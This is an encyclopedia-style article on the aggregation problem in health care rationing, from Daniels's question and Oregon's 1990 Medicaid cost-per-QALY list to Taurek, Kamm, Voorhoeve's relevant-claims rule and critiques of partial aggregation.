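# Daniels's aggregation problem: when many small health benefits outweigh a few large ones

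## Daniels's question and Oregon's first list of treatments

The aggregation problem is the open question in health care ethics of how to choose between helping many people a little and helping a few people a great deal when there is not enough money to do both. The American philosopher Norman Daniels gave the problem its standard wording. He asked when "an aggregation of modest benefits to larger numbers of people" should outweigh "more significant benefits to fewer people." Aggregation here means adding up the benefits to different people and weighing the total against benefits to others.

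*Rationing fairly* (Daniels 1996), first published in *Bioethics* in 1993, described rationing as knowingly leaving some legitimate needs unmet. Unlike money, health care, schooling and legal help are "lumpy", meaning that they lose value when divided. Half an operation is no use to anyone, so some people get what they need while others with equally real needs go without.

Daniels considered aggregation one of four rationing problems that ethics had not yet solved. He set them out again in "Four Unsolved Rationing Problems: A Challenge" (*Hastings Center Report*, 1994), and McKneally, Dickens and colleagues (1997) presented the list to Canadian doctors in *Bioethics for clinicians*. The other three are the priorities problem, the problem of fair chances and best outcomes, and the democracy problem. The priorities problem is how much precedence to give the sickest or most disabled patients.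 The problem of fair chances and best outcomes is how far to favor the patients who would gain most from a scarce treatment, rather than give every patient some chance at it. The democracy problem is when a fair democratic process is the only way to determine what result is fair.

In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, the philosopher Frances Kamm accepts that a health service may rightly choose a drug that saves two hundred people over an equally costly one that saves only a hundred of those people. Kamm also sees nothing unfair in preferring a small benefit for many to the same small benefit for a few. The difficulty begins when the benefits differ in size and the smaller ones go to the larger group.

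### QALYs and cost-effectiveness analysis

To compare treatments as different as a hip replacement and a vaccine, health economists usually use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health or a longer time in worse health judged equal to it. Allhoff (2005), in *The Oregon Plan and QALYs*, calculates QALYs by multiplying the years a patient will live by a coefficient between 0 and 1 for the quality of those years. Ten years at 0.8 equal eight QALYs, so raising someone from 0.8 to full health for ten years yields two QALYs, the same as giving a dying person two more years in full health.

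Cost-effectiveness analysis ranks treatments by their cost per unit of expected health benefit, and the planner funds those with the lowest cost per unit first. Hadorn, in *Oregon priority setting process*, cites Milton Weinstein and William Stason's standard result that this procedure yields the greatest possible expected health benefit from a given budget. If a funded treatment produced less health per dollar than an unfunded one, moving a dollar from the first to the second would raise the total benefit, so the total is at its maximum when no such move remains.

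Few people object when the treatments compete for the same patients. Daniels (1998), in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, found the moral dispute in comparisons between different groups of patients. As a test, he asked whether we should be neutral between giving 1,000 people one QALY each and giving 50 people twenty each. Both options produce 1,000 QALYs, so at equal cost the analysis gives no reason to prefer either, and adding one person to the first group would make it the better choice. The total is also the same if 365,000 people gain one healthy day each. Accepting such trades at any scale is called full aggregation, the view that any benefit, however small, can outweigh any other if enough people receive it.

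Daniels rejected the underlying assumption, which he identified as utilitarian, that a benefit to one person always compensates for a loss to another. He took the objection from John Rawls, who argued that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. A patient who accepts a shorter life in return for a more comfortable one gets the comfort, but when a health service makes the same exchange between two patients, one bears the loss and the other gets the benefit.

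The philosopher Peter Singer, who supports cost-effectiveness analysis, starts from such choices within a life. Suppose everyone would be indifferent between ten years with quadriplegia and five years without it. Quadriplegia then halves the value of a year, and Singer concludes that curing two people of it is as good as saving the life of a third, if all three would live ten years. Kamm replies by applying the same reasoning to a permanently damaged ankle. If people judge life with the damaged ankle to be 95% as good, each cure is worth half a QALY over ten years, so curing twenty-one ankles (10.5 QALYs) is better than saving someone for ten years (10 QALYs). The reply works only against someone who finds that conclusion unacceptable. A committed defender of full aggregation could accept it and say that people are bad at judging large numbers of small gains.

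### Aggregation and priority for the worst off

The ankle example mixes two of Daniels's problems, because the person facing death is also much worse off than the twenty-one. Someone might favor saving the life only because that person is the worst off, without objecting to adding up benefits across people.

Kamm separates the two with a case in which every patient has the same disability. A health service can either improve the disability very slightly in a great many patients or cure one patient completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,001 patients each have a quality of life of 0.6, and the money can either raise 1,000 of them to 0.601 or raise one of them to 1. The first option adds 1.0 QALY a year in total and the second adds 0.4. Kamm cautiously judges that choosing the cure would not be morally unreasonable and might not be unfair, because it makes a large difference to one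 life, while the alternative makes a barely perceptible difference to each of many.

Priority for the worst off cannot explain that judgment, since everyone starts out equally badly off. If anything, it favors the tiny improvements, because each of them goes to someone still at the bottom, while most of the cured patient's gain comes after that patient is already better off than the rest. So a person who prefers the cure must be objecting to adding up benefits across people. Most real disputes, including the one in Oregon that made the problem famous, involve both this objection and concern for the worst off.

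### Oregon's plan and its formula

Medicaid is the American public insurance program for people with low incomes, run by the states with federal support. In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped its Medicaid program from paying for most organ transplants. The program then refused a bone-marrow transplant to Coby Howard, a boy with leukemia, and the public outcry led legislators to look for a more defensible way to choose what to cover (Baker 1999, lecture notes). The state could hold down spending by covering fewer people, paying doctors and hospitals less, or covering fewer services. Many of its poor already had no coverage, and it had trouble finding doctors who would take Medicaid patients.

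Legislators therefore chose to cut services and use the savings to cover more people. Before the plan, Oregon's Medicaid program covered people with incomes up to 58% of the federal poverty level. The new target was everyone below 100%, according to *Priority setting in health care*, a review of eight countries' experience. By Baker's figures, this would raise the number of eligible people from 130,000 to 210,000.

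A 1989 Oregon law created the Health Services Commission to rank health services from most to least important. Its members were five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker and four representatives of purchasers and consumers of care, according to *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* by DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked for the state on the plan. They found no precedent for what the law required.

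The commission's unit was a pair: one condition together with one treatment for it. Its first method was to give each of about 1,600 pairs a score,

score = cost of treatment ÷ (net benefit × duration),

and to sort the pairs from the lowest score to the highest. Officials would then go down the list adding up expected spending until they reached the sum the legislature was willing to provide. Medicaid would pay for everything above that line and nothing below it.

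Net benefit was the patient's expected quality of life with the treatment minus the expected quality without it. To calculate each expected quality, the commission listed the possible outcomes, multiplied the probability of each by a quality value between 0 and 1, and added the results. If an untreated disease always kills, and treatment restores nine patients in ten to full health while the tenth dies, the net benefit is 0.9. Multiplying the net benefit by the years the effect lasts gives QALYs, so the score is a cost per QALY.

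Clinicians estimated the probabilities for most treatments because outcome studies were lacking. The quality values came from the public. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) describes a telephone survey in which 1,001 residents rated six limits on daily functioning and 23 symptoms from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). Baker reports, for example, that a year of chronic pain or stiffness was valued at 0.747 of a healthy year.

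### Why tooth capping came out ahead

The commission released its ranking in June 1990, and critics soon found placements that looked absurd. In the most quoted example, the physician David Hadorn pointed out in 1991 that capping a tooth ranked above appendectomy, the removal of an inflamed appendix, which can kill if left untreated. Daniels explains that an appendectomy cost about $4,000, many times the price of a cap, and that the combined benefit of many caps exceeded the benefit of one appendectomy.

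The table shows how this happens. Apart from Daniels's rough price for the appendectomy, its figures are invented.

| | Appendectomy | Tooth cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per patient | $4,000 | $40 |
| Gain in quality of life | 1.0 for 40 years | 0.1 for 5 years |
| QALYs per patient | 40 | 0.5 |
| Cost per QALY | $100 | $80 |
| Patients treated for $4,000 | 1 | 100 |
| QALYs for $4,000 | 40 | 50 |

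An appendectomy does eighty times as much good per patient as a tooth cap. But the price of one appendectomy buys a hundred caps, which at half a QALY each produce 50 QALYs in total, compared with 40 from the appendectomy.

Dividing by cost makes the formula add benefits across patients, although it contains no explicit sum and could be read as a simple measure of value for money. Suppose a cap costs *c* and yields *b* QALYs, and an appendectomy costs *C* and yields *B*. The cap ranks higher when *c*/*b* is less than *C*/*B*, or equivalently when (*C*/*c*) × *b* is greater than *B*. Since *C*/*c* is the number of people who could have a cap for the price of one appendectomy, the left-hand side is their total benefit. The ranking therefore compares that total with the benefit to the single appendectomy patient.

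Ranking treatments by cost per QALY applies full aggregation, so the inequality sets no minimum for *b*. A treatment worth 0.005 QALY, or less than two healthy days, would still rank above the appendectomy if it cost 20 cents per person, because $4,000 would then buy 100 QALYs spread over 20,000 people.

Critics objected to the order of the list, which did not by itself deny anyone an appendectomy. That could have happened only if the money had run out between the two treatments, and their scores were so close that the cutoff would most likely have fallen above both or below both. David Eddy, a physician and specialist in medical decision analysis, put the score for appendectomy at just $122 per QALY in a 1991 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that Baker summarizes.

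### Explanations of the failure

According to DiPrete and Coffman, every member of the commission, physician or not, found that the result conflicted with their own judgment. They give the example of correcting a bad bite caused by thumb-sucking, which ranked above moderately expensive and moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. They concluded that such a formula can gauge what it costs to remedy a condition but not how important it is to treat it. This is not quite right about the arithmetic, because a condition's seriousness does raise the net benefit, often by a lot. But a low enough price can make up for any difference in seriousness.

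The commission gave up the formula and ranked broad categories of care instead. Oregon still runs Medicaid on a descendant of that list, and its first 470 lines are funded through December 31, 2026, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List of Health Services*. Observers kept arguing about what had gone wrong in 1990.

Hadorn's answer, in his 1991 article subtitled "Cost-effectiveness Meets the Rule of Rescue", was the rule of rescue, the strong sense of duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, whatever the cost. The rule fits the appendectomy well. It fits the thumb-sucking example less well, because DiPrete and Coffman speak of very serious conditions in general, not only deadly ones. It doesn't apply to Kamm's same-disability case, where nobody's life is at stake. It is also somewhat odd to apply the rule to a list, which governs the care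 of future patients whom nobody can yet identify, though perhaps readers of the list pictured a particular person with appendicitis.

Eddy thought that many critics had overlooked cost. On Daniels's account of his argument, people react to such rankings by comparing one patient with one patient. One appendectomy matters more than one tooth cap, because it saves a life while the cap relieves pain and preserves a tooth, so the ranking looks like a blunder. But the ranking compared one operation with the many caps that the same money could buy. Eddy's own example was surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo implants outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. Caps for teeth with exposed pulp ranked nearly as high as this surgery, and Baker reports that the choice was between one operation and capping 105 teeth.

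This describes the reaction well but doesn't settle whether the reaction was a mistake. People may have forgotten the numbers, in which case hearing about the 105 teeth should change their minds. Or they might still choose the operation after hearing the figure, because they think no amount of dental work outweighs saving a life. Daniels observes that our intuitions are much less developed when we compare one person with many, which is a reason for caution about both readings.

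Eddy also suggested that the score include what he called "vicarious utility", the value people place on living in a society where others get life-saving care. Oregon's survey had not measured this benefit, but better questions could. Including it would raise the value of an appendectomy by a finite amount, so it would take more tooth caps to outweigh one. Enough caps would still outweigh it, and anyone who objects to adding up small benefits in this way would still object.

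A third explanation is that the data were bad. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to the editor about Eddy's article, summarizes part of his diagnosis as errors in the cost figures and loose definitions of the health states in the survey. Baker adds overly broad categories and mistakes about outcomes and their duration. When scores are close, small errors can change the ranking. In the table above, a cap would drop below the appendectomy if it actually cost $55.

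*Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) provides the best evidence on this point. It compares the order of the 1990 list with two other orderings, using a rank correlation, which is +1 when two lists agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The 1990 list had a correlation of +0.99 with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data, so the commission had applied its formula faithfully, but a correlation of −0.08 with estimates from published economic studies. Errors in the published estimates would move the correlation toward zero, but a value that low still makes it unlikely that the 1990 list was a sound application of cost-effectiveness analysis. The lists of 1991 to 1993, which the commission did not base on the formula, agreed somewhat better with the published studies, with correlations between +0.24 and +0.39.

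So the placement of tooth capping may well have been an accident of poor figures, and it is weak evidence of what a careful analysis would have recommended. Better methods would not necessarily have ranked the appendectomy higher, though. Oregon valued a healthy year four decades away the same as one today, while economists commonly discount later years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the appendectomy's benefit falls from 40 QALYs to about 17, and its cost per QALY rises to about $233. The cap's benefit comes early, so its cost per QALY rises only from $80 to about $92. Whatever the data, some cheap treatment with a small benefit can always rank above an expensive one that saves a life.

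The Oregon episode is suggestive but confounded evidence about aggregation. The people responsible for a real budget saw what full aggregation produced, and all of them rejected it. But the patients who fared badly under it were also the worst off, many of them faced death, and the figures were unreliable, so any of these could explain the rejection. Nor did anyone in Oregon ask the public to choose between one operation and 105 caps and record the answer. The episode also doesn't show that people refuse to add up benefits at all. Daniels, drawing on a 1993 book by Kamm, thought that most of us accept some kinds of aggregation and resist others, and that the hard part is to say which.

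## Rules that count some small benefits and not others

A rule can add up all benefits, as Oregon's formula did, or none. Either approach gives a definite answer to Daniels's question without sorting benefits into those that count toward a total and those that don't. Most of the rules philosophers have proposed are attempts to find a defensible position in between.

### Taurek's refusal to add

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that the number of people on each side of a choice should make no difference in itself. In his main case, six people will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth of it. Taurek would flip a coin, giving each of the six an even chance of surviving, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five. Many people find it obvious that the five should get the drug, since five deaths are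 worse than one.

Taurek asked readers to suppose that the drug belongs to the one person, whom he called David. He argued that David does nothing wrong if he takes it himself. The five cannot persuade David by saying that their deaths would be worse, because he can ask "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose a life, just as David would, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. In the same way, many people's minor headaches never add up to anyone having a migraine. Taurek was willing to add up objects, and would save five valuable things from a fire rather than one. But he thought a person's loss mattered because of what it meant to that person.

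Taurek moved from David's choice to everyone else's by assuming that a third party with no special obligations may do for David whatever David may do for himself. He accepted the hard consequence that a third party may save one person's arm and let a stranger die, since the arm's owner may make the same choice. Parfit (1978) began his reply, *Innumerate Ethics*, with this case. He asked whether some difference between the third party and the arm's owner could mean that only the third party ought to save the life. One obvious difference is that the owner would be giving up an arm and the third party would not.

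In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, Kamm argues that someone may keep medicine that will save their own leg, even if another person could use it to save two. But an impartial official distributing a publicly owned drug should give it to the person who would otherwise lose two legs. A health service is in the official's position, so Taurek's argument from what David may do has little force for it.

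### The argument from separate persons

Taurek's other point, that nobody suffers the total, does not depend on who owns the drug. It is part of the separateness-of-persons objection that Daniels took from Rawls, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People are separate. Each has one life, and nobody lives the sum of several lives.
2. So a gain to one person does not repay another person for a loss.
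3. Anyone who makes a choice that leaves a person with a loss must therefore be able to justify it to that person.
4. The only justification available is what some other person, taken singly, would otherwise have lost.
5. So if each of the others had less at stake, no number of them can justify the choice.

T. M. Scanlon based his moral theory, contractualism, on justification to each person. In *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, van Gils (2019) quotes the theory's central claim that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles "that no one could reasonably reject." Objections to principles come from individuals, so a large group has no collective objection to set against one person's. According to Joseph Raz, whom van Gils cites, aggregation first drew Scanlon to contractualism.

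The fourth step is the most doubtful. Someone who favors adding up benefits can agree that we owe everyone a justification, and can tell the person who wasn't helped that a thousand other people needed help too and each of them matters as much. The fourth step also rules out adding up benefits much larger than headache relief, because it allows only pairwise comparison, which weighs what one person stands to lose against what one other person stands to lose. The person with the strongest claim (moral call on help) is then always helped first, so a health service must set one broken leg before it treats any number of broken arms.

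### Singer's case for adding

The second step conflicts with Singer's argument from trade-offs within a life, which Kamm answered with the case of the twenty-one damaged ankles. Kamm objects that Singer's argument treats an exchange between people like an exchange within one life, and that it adds together the benefits to two people with quadriplegia to match a third person's loss.

Singer also argues that an impartial allocator should choose what anyone would choose if they did not know which patient they would turn out to be. Kamm mentions this argument and rejects it. In the ankle case, it favors adding up the small benefits. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the twenty-two patients can expect about 9.55 QALYs if the money goes to the ankles (a 21-in-22 chance of ten healthy years), but about 9.52 if it goes to saving the life. Daniels points out that people disagree about whether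 someone in that position should gamble. If they must instead identify with each patient in turn and refuse to gamble, they would be unlikely to let one person die so that the others could have better ankles.

### Kamm's sore throats and arms

Kamm also imagines many people with mild headaches. Each would give up the price of an aspirin, but no more, to help someone with appendicitis who will otherwise die. If there are enough of them, full aggregation implies that their combined headaches are worse than the death. Kamm presumes that learning this would not lead any of them to keep the money. It would be a "bizarre mistake of reason" to treat the sum of many small losses like one person's very large loss.

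The principle behind this judgment concerns what individuals must do for each other. An otherwise healthy person has a duty to put up with a sore throat if that will save a stranger's life. Kamm holds that as long as each person has this duty, no number of sore throats can outweigh a life. Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, traces the principle's appeal to a kind of unanimity. The life comes first from the dying person's point of view and from that of each person with a sore throat, even after allowing for the extra concern that people with sore throats may have for themselves.

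Nobody has a duty to give up an arm to save a stranger's life, so in 1993 Kamm wondered whether saving enough arms might outweigh saving a life. Kamm later wrote that this might be permissible when a funder must choose between research on a disease that takes ten years of life from a few people and research on one that withers an arm in many. On this approach, modest benefits can outweigh a life only if no recipient would have a duty to sacrifice their own benefit to save it. Kamm does not say how many such benefits it would take.

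Kamm took a stricter view in *Intricate Ethics* (2007), arguing that 10,000 people's claims to a cure for paraplegia could not together outweigh one person's claim to life, even though nobody has a duty to accept paraplegia for a stranger's sake. Voorhoeve considers this position absurd as guidance for Britain's National Health Service and adds that the appeal to each person's point of view cannot support it.

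Small benefits could also matter by breaking ties. Suppose a doctor can save either of two people, and saving the second would also cure a sore throat. Cost-effectiveness analysis favors saving the second because of the sore throat. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, defend the judgment that the doctor should flip a coin, because this gives each person a 50% chance of living and no number of cured sore throats can justify taking that chance away. Kamm suggests that a larger benefit might break the tie. If a scarce drug would save either of two people with paraplegia, but would also cure the paraplegia of only one, it might be right to choose that one. A cure for a paralyzed finger would not be enough. So Kamm seems willing to choose between two lives on the basis of a cure for paraplegia, while denying that curing 10,000 cases of it can outweigh saving one life.

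Daniels thought Kamm had given the aggregation problem important structure, but not an adequate framework for many real choices. This criticism is easy to understand, because few treatments on a list like Oregon's are as easy to classify as curing a sore throat or saving an arm, and many compete with treatments for conditions that aren't fatal. Daniels also suspected that Kamm had reached her principles only by ignoring how much people differ in their responses to some of the cases.

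### Voorhoeve's rule for relevant claims

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed a more general rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It is a form of partial aggregation, the view that we may add up benefits only when each is large enough compared with what the other side stands to lose. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, gives it in five steps:

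1. Everyone whose health is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. The right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

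Voorhoeve counts a claim as relevant if the person who has it could put it ahead of the strongest competing claim while favoring themselves over strangers as much as morality permits. For example, someone may spend their own money on avoiding paraplegia rather than on curing a stranger's fatal illness, although the opposite choice would be admirable. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death, and enough cases of it outweigh a life. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a day's mild headache, so such headaches are not relevant to death, and no number of them outweighs a life.

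Voorhoeve presents this rule as a compromise between adding claims together and comparing them in pairs. Adding gives each person's equal claim equal importance, so satisfying ten such claims is ten times as important as satisfying one. Pairwise comparison favors the person with the most to lose. The rule lets a planner add claims together unless they are so weak that even the people who have them ought to give way to that person.

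*Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* (Voorhoeve 2018) applies the rule to a plan that the Dutch Council for Public Health and Health Care proposed in 2006. The council measured a condition's annual burden from 0 (no health problems) to 1 (death). The health system would pay nothing for conditions with a burden below 0.1, such as a fungal infection of the toenails. For other conditions, it would pay at most €80,000 times the annual burden for each healthy year gained. It would therefore pay up to €4.8 million (60 healthy years at €80,000 each) to save a twenty-year-old who would then live to eighty. The table, which uses an invented burden for the toenail infection, shows how many patients with a lesser condition it would take to match that one life.

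| Condition | Healthy years gained per cure | Most the plan would pay per cure | Cures to match one life, by simple adding | Cures to match one life, under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraplegia for 60 years (burden 0.3) | 18 | €432,000 | 4 | 12 |
| Erectile dysfunction for 10 years (burden 0.1) | 1 | €8,000 | 60 | 600 |
| Toenail infection for 10 years (burden 0.01) | 0.1 | nothing | 600 | no number is enough |

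Because the plan gives extra weight to severe conditions, it requires 12 cures of paraplegia instead of 4 to match a life, and 600 cures of erectile dysfunction instead of 60. Weighting alone would not exclude toenail cures, since 60,000 of them would match a life without the cutoff. The Dutch government at first rejected the council's proposals, but a coalition agreement in 2012 endorsed both parts in outline.

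Voorhoeve defends the plan's general form but not its cutoff, because what matters to a person is the loss over a whole life. A condition with an annual burden of 0.09 would fall below the cutoff, yet over sixty years the patient would lose 5.4 healthy years. Nobody has to give up five years of life to save a young stranger, so the patient's claim is relevant. Voorhoeve tentatively holds that the duty to save a stranger requires giving up no more than a few months of healthy life. That would put the threshold at a lifetime loss of 0.33 healthy years (about four months) or less.

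By that figure, Kamm's ankles would count, since each deprives its owner of half a healthy year over the ten years. So would the tooth cap in the invented Oregon figures, which was also worth half a QALY. The rule gives extra weight to the person facing death, so outweighing that person's claim would take more ankles or caps than simple adding requires, but some number would be enough. Someone who thinks that no amount of dental work should outweigh a life would have to set the threshold higher, and therefore hold that people must sacrifice more for strangers than Voorhoeve believes.

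Voorhoeve answers Daniels that many modest benefits can outweigh a larger one when each recipient could decently refuse to give up their own benefit so that someone else could have the larger one. This leaves open how much people must sacrifice for strangers, which Voorhoeve admits is vague, and how much extra weight stronger claims should get. Voorhoeve confines the rule to cases where the outcomes are certain and the claims on each side are either all relevant or all irrelevant. Cases that involve risk, or that mix relevant and irrelevant claims on one side, are harder.

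### Double threshold prioritarianism

Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all accept a higher cost per health benefit when a condition is more severe. Ehlert (2025), in *Double Threshold Prioritarianism*, develops a rule for systems of this kind that Gustavsson and Juth proposed in 2019. It builds on prioritarianism, the view that a given benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian ranks outcomes by the sum

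*f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*w*ₙ),

where each *w* is one person's level of well-being and *f* is a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root.

Suppose treatment raises a cancer patient from 1 to 9 on a health scale from 0 to 10. If health is valued by its square root, that benefit is worth √9 − √1 = 2, while relieving a headache that has lowered someone from 9 to 8.99 is worth about 0.0017. Relieving roughly 1,200 headaches would then outweigh treating the cancer, compared with 800 if one added up the health gained. These levels are invented, but under any such function some finite number of headaches would be enough, so prioritarianism alone does not solve the aggregation problem.

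Gustavsson and Juth therefore added thresholds at 2 and 8, which divide people into the worst off, the moderately badly off and the best off. The prioritarian sum still determines most choices, but the rule forbids shifting resources from the worst off to the best off, however large the total benefit. In Daniels's problem, the rule allows many modest benefits to outweigh fewer large ones unless they go to the best off at the expense of the worst off.

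Ehlert tests the rule on a choice between curing one person of a life-threatening pancreatic cancer and curing 40 million people of a 30-minute headache each, about 2,300 years in total. Ehlert places the cancer patient among the worst off and the headache sufferers among the best off, so the cancer patient takes priority. The second test is a choice between treating one person's broken leg and treating two people's broken arms. All three patients are in the middle group, where the rule allows adding benefits together, so treating the two broken arms can take priority.

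The rule depends on how badly off people are and sets no minimum size for a benefit. Within a group, benefits can be added without limit. Kamm's equally disabled patients, with a quality of life of 0.6, are all in the middle group, and the prioritarian sum favors a thousand tiny improvements over one complete cure. So the rule fails to protect the large benefit in the case that separates aggregation from concern for the worst off. Voorhoeve's rule would probably support the cure, since nobody could decently insist on a barely perceptible improvement when it would deny a stranger a full recovery.

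Some patients also cannot be clearly assigned to a group. In one of Ehlert's examples, Jack has a health level of 9 and Jill a level of 2. Both fall ill and will drop to 1 without treatment. Treatment would return either of them to their former level. Jill should come first if they are judged by their former health, although Jack stands to gain eight times as much. If they are judged by their health without treatment, they are equally badly off, and treating Jack seems reasonable. Ehlert keeps the rule neutral in this case and leaves the choice to other principles.

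The first of two further objections Ehlert discusses is that the thresholds are arbitrary, which is hardest on people just above the lower one. Ehlert replies that the thresholds are limits on what may be traded, so moving people across them has no value in itself. The distance between the worst off and the best off is what matters, and the exact position of the thresholds could depend on how health is distributed. This reply helps only a little, because enough small benefits to the best off can still outweigh the claim of a patient at 2.1 but never that of a patient at 1.9.

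The other objection is that the rule's priorities can be circular. The rule can put large benefits for 100,000 moderately badly off people ahead of a minor benefit for one of the worst off, and still larger benefits for a billion of the best off ahead of the benefits for the 100,000. Yet it puts the minor benefit for the one person ahead of the benefits for the billion. Ehlert replies that the rule ranks priorities under particular conditions and does not rank outcomes as better or worse, and that real priority setting is often circular too. That may remove the logical objection, but a planner who has all three options still doesn't know which to choose.

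Ehlert accepts that the rule might leave little or nothing for the best off, and welcomes this while resources are scarce because it leaves more for people who are worse off. Ehlert would return to full aggregation if resources were abundant. Even under scarcity, Ehlert wants planners to balance the rule against need and cost-effectiveness, but doesn't say how much weight to give each.

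## Objections to counting only some benefits

Partial aggregation gives answers many people find right when a choice involves two groups and everyone in a group has the same claim. Problems arise when the choice involves a third group, different claims on one side, a series of slightly different harms, or risk. Most of the examples below use figures from Joe Horton's article "Always Aggregate" (2018). Under partial aggregation, saving twenty people's arms outweighs saving one person's life, and saving 4,000 people's fingers outweighs saving twenty people's arms, but no number of fingers outweighs a life.

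### Cycles

Those three judgments form a cycle. A health service that follows them saves the arms rather than the life, the fingers rather than the arms, and the life rather than the fingers.

Voorhoeve's rule gives a definite answer when all three groups need help at once, because it measures every claim against the strongest competing one. The claims to save a finger are too weak to count against a death, so the rule ignores them. The claims to save an arm together outweigh the claim to save a life, so the service saves the arms.

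If nobody were dying, though, the same rule would save the 4,000 people's fingers. Adding a dying person moves help from them to twenty others, and the dying person still gets none. This violates a common principle of rational choice, that a new option should not change the choice between the old ones. In a real budget, money for finger surgery could depend on whether someone had proposed a life-saving program, even if the planners rejected it.

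Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that the dying person changes what the other options mean, because letting that person die would be disrespectful if done to save fingers but not if done to save enough arms. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, finds this convincing, and doubts that the relation "ought to be chosen over" must avoid circles at all. Even a utilitarian can end up in one. Suppose three candidates want the same prize, and everyone else's happiness favors A over B, B over C, and A over C. If C would be miserable at losing to A in particular, a utilitarian should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

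But the appeal to respect doesn't justify ignoring small benefits when the dying patient gets treated anyway. Tomlin imagines a hospital trust with $1 million. One patient is dying and cheap to save, some have severe impairments that are extremely expensive to treat, and a great many have mild impairments that are cheap to treat. If every use of the budget is compared with preventing the death, the mild impairments are too small to count. The trust then saves the dying patient and spends the rest on the severe impairments, although it would have chosen to treat the mild ones if the dying patient had never arrived.

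The trust could instead settle the strongest claim first, set it aside, and weigh the remaining claims against each other. Tomlin tests this with a life that costs $500,000 to save, 40 severe impairments that cost $25,000 each to treat, and 10,000 mild ones that cost $100 each. The same $500,000 would treat twenty severe impairments, which together outweigh the life, so the trust treats those and spends its other $500,000 on 5,000 mild ones. On Tomlin's assumptions, however, ten severe impairments would have been enough. The $250,000 spent on the other ten would do more good if it treated mild impairments, but then money that could have helped save a life would go to claims too weak to count against that life. Tomlin leaves open which use of the money shows proper respect.

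### Equal additions

Suppose a health service can prevent either twenty people from losing an arm each or 4,000 people from losing a finger each. The rule favors saving the fingers. If one dying person is added to each group, the two deaths should cancel out and leave the choice unchanged. But the rule doesn't count the loss of a finger when someone in the other group would die, so the service switches to the group that would lose arms.

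Tomlin showed that a death on one side can be enough to cause trouble if the ambiguous phrase "strongest competing claim" means the strongest claim anywhere in the choice. In Tomlin's story, retold here with Horton's figures, a lifeboat crew is on its way to save the 4,000 fingers when it learns that someone in that group is also dying. The fingers no longer count, and twenty arms outweigh one life, so the crew's ethics adviser tells it to turn around. The group has become less worth rescuing because one of its members is dying.

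A rule for counting only some benefits could compare each claim with the strongest claim in the opposing group, but it would then treat identical claims differently. Suppose we can save either one life or twenty arms, and the arms only just outweigh the life. We then add one finger to the side with the life and a billion fingers to the side with the arms. The single finger counts because it competes only with arms and fingers, while the billion fingers don't count because they compete with a death. The single finger may tip the balance, in which case the rule would have us save one life and one finger instead of twenty arms and a billion fingers.

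The lifeboat case violates the principle that adding a claim to a group should never make the group less worth saving. The billion-fingers case violates the principle that equally strong claims deserve equal weight. Tomlin tried two more readings, found that each violated the first principle, and came to doubt that any reading could satisfy both. Before working out the cases, Tomlin had been prepared to accept this form of partial aggregation. In *The relevance view*, Mann answers Tomlin by defending and extending the view. Mann returns to the subject in a doctoral thesis, *The Relevance View* (2026).

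Victor Tadros suggested in 2019 that relevance should be local, so that losing a finger can never count against a death but can still count against losing an arm in the same choice. Van Gils and Tomlin turned this idea into a procedure. As van Gils describes it, the procedure starts with the strongest claims and cancels equal ones on opposite sides. It then matches any that remain with enough weaker but relevant claims on the other side, sets the matched claims aside, and moves down to the next strongest.

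When a dying person is added to each group, their claims cancel and saving the fingers still takes priority. Cancelling equal claims also leaves the lifeboat's course unchanged. If saving nineteen arms matters exactly as much as saving one life, those claims cancel too, leaving one arm to be weighed against 4,000 fingers.

Claims can often be matched in more than one way, which is a problem. In the following example from van Gils, level 1 claims are the strongest. Two claims at one level match one claim at the next stronger level, and a claim counts against a stronger one only if they are at most two levels apart.

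| Level | Claims in group A | Claims in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 |

Two of B's level 2 claims match A's level 1 claim, which leaves B with one level 2 claim. That claim can be matched with either A's two level 3 claims or A's four level 4 claims. If it is matched with the level 3 claims, B's twenty level 6 claims outweigh A's remaining four level 4 claims, and B wins. If it is matched with the level 4 claims, B's level 6 claims are too weak to count against A's remaining two level 3 claims, and A wins. Van Gils considers matching the strongest claims first, matching in whatever way favors the person with the strongest claim, and treating the choice as open.

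Another difficulty is that claims don't always match in whole numbers. One person who will lose 50 QALYs matches two and a half people who will lose 20 each, so half a claim can be left over. Van Gils would let weaker claims compete only with the leftover part. But if that part is a thousandth of a grave claim, the choice of whose life to save could then depend on a sore throat.

Horton (2018) argues that local relevance also fails when the same claims are added to both sides, because the addition can reverse the result. Under local relevance, saving one life takes priority over saving 4,000 fingers. But if each side also includes saving twenty arms, van Gils's procedure matches the life with nineteen of the arms on the fingers' side. The twentieth arm there cancels one arm on the life's side. The 4,000 fingers then outweigh the remaining nineteen arms, so the side with the fingers wins.

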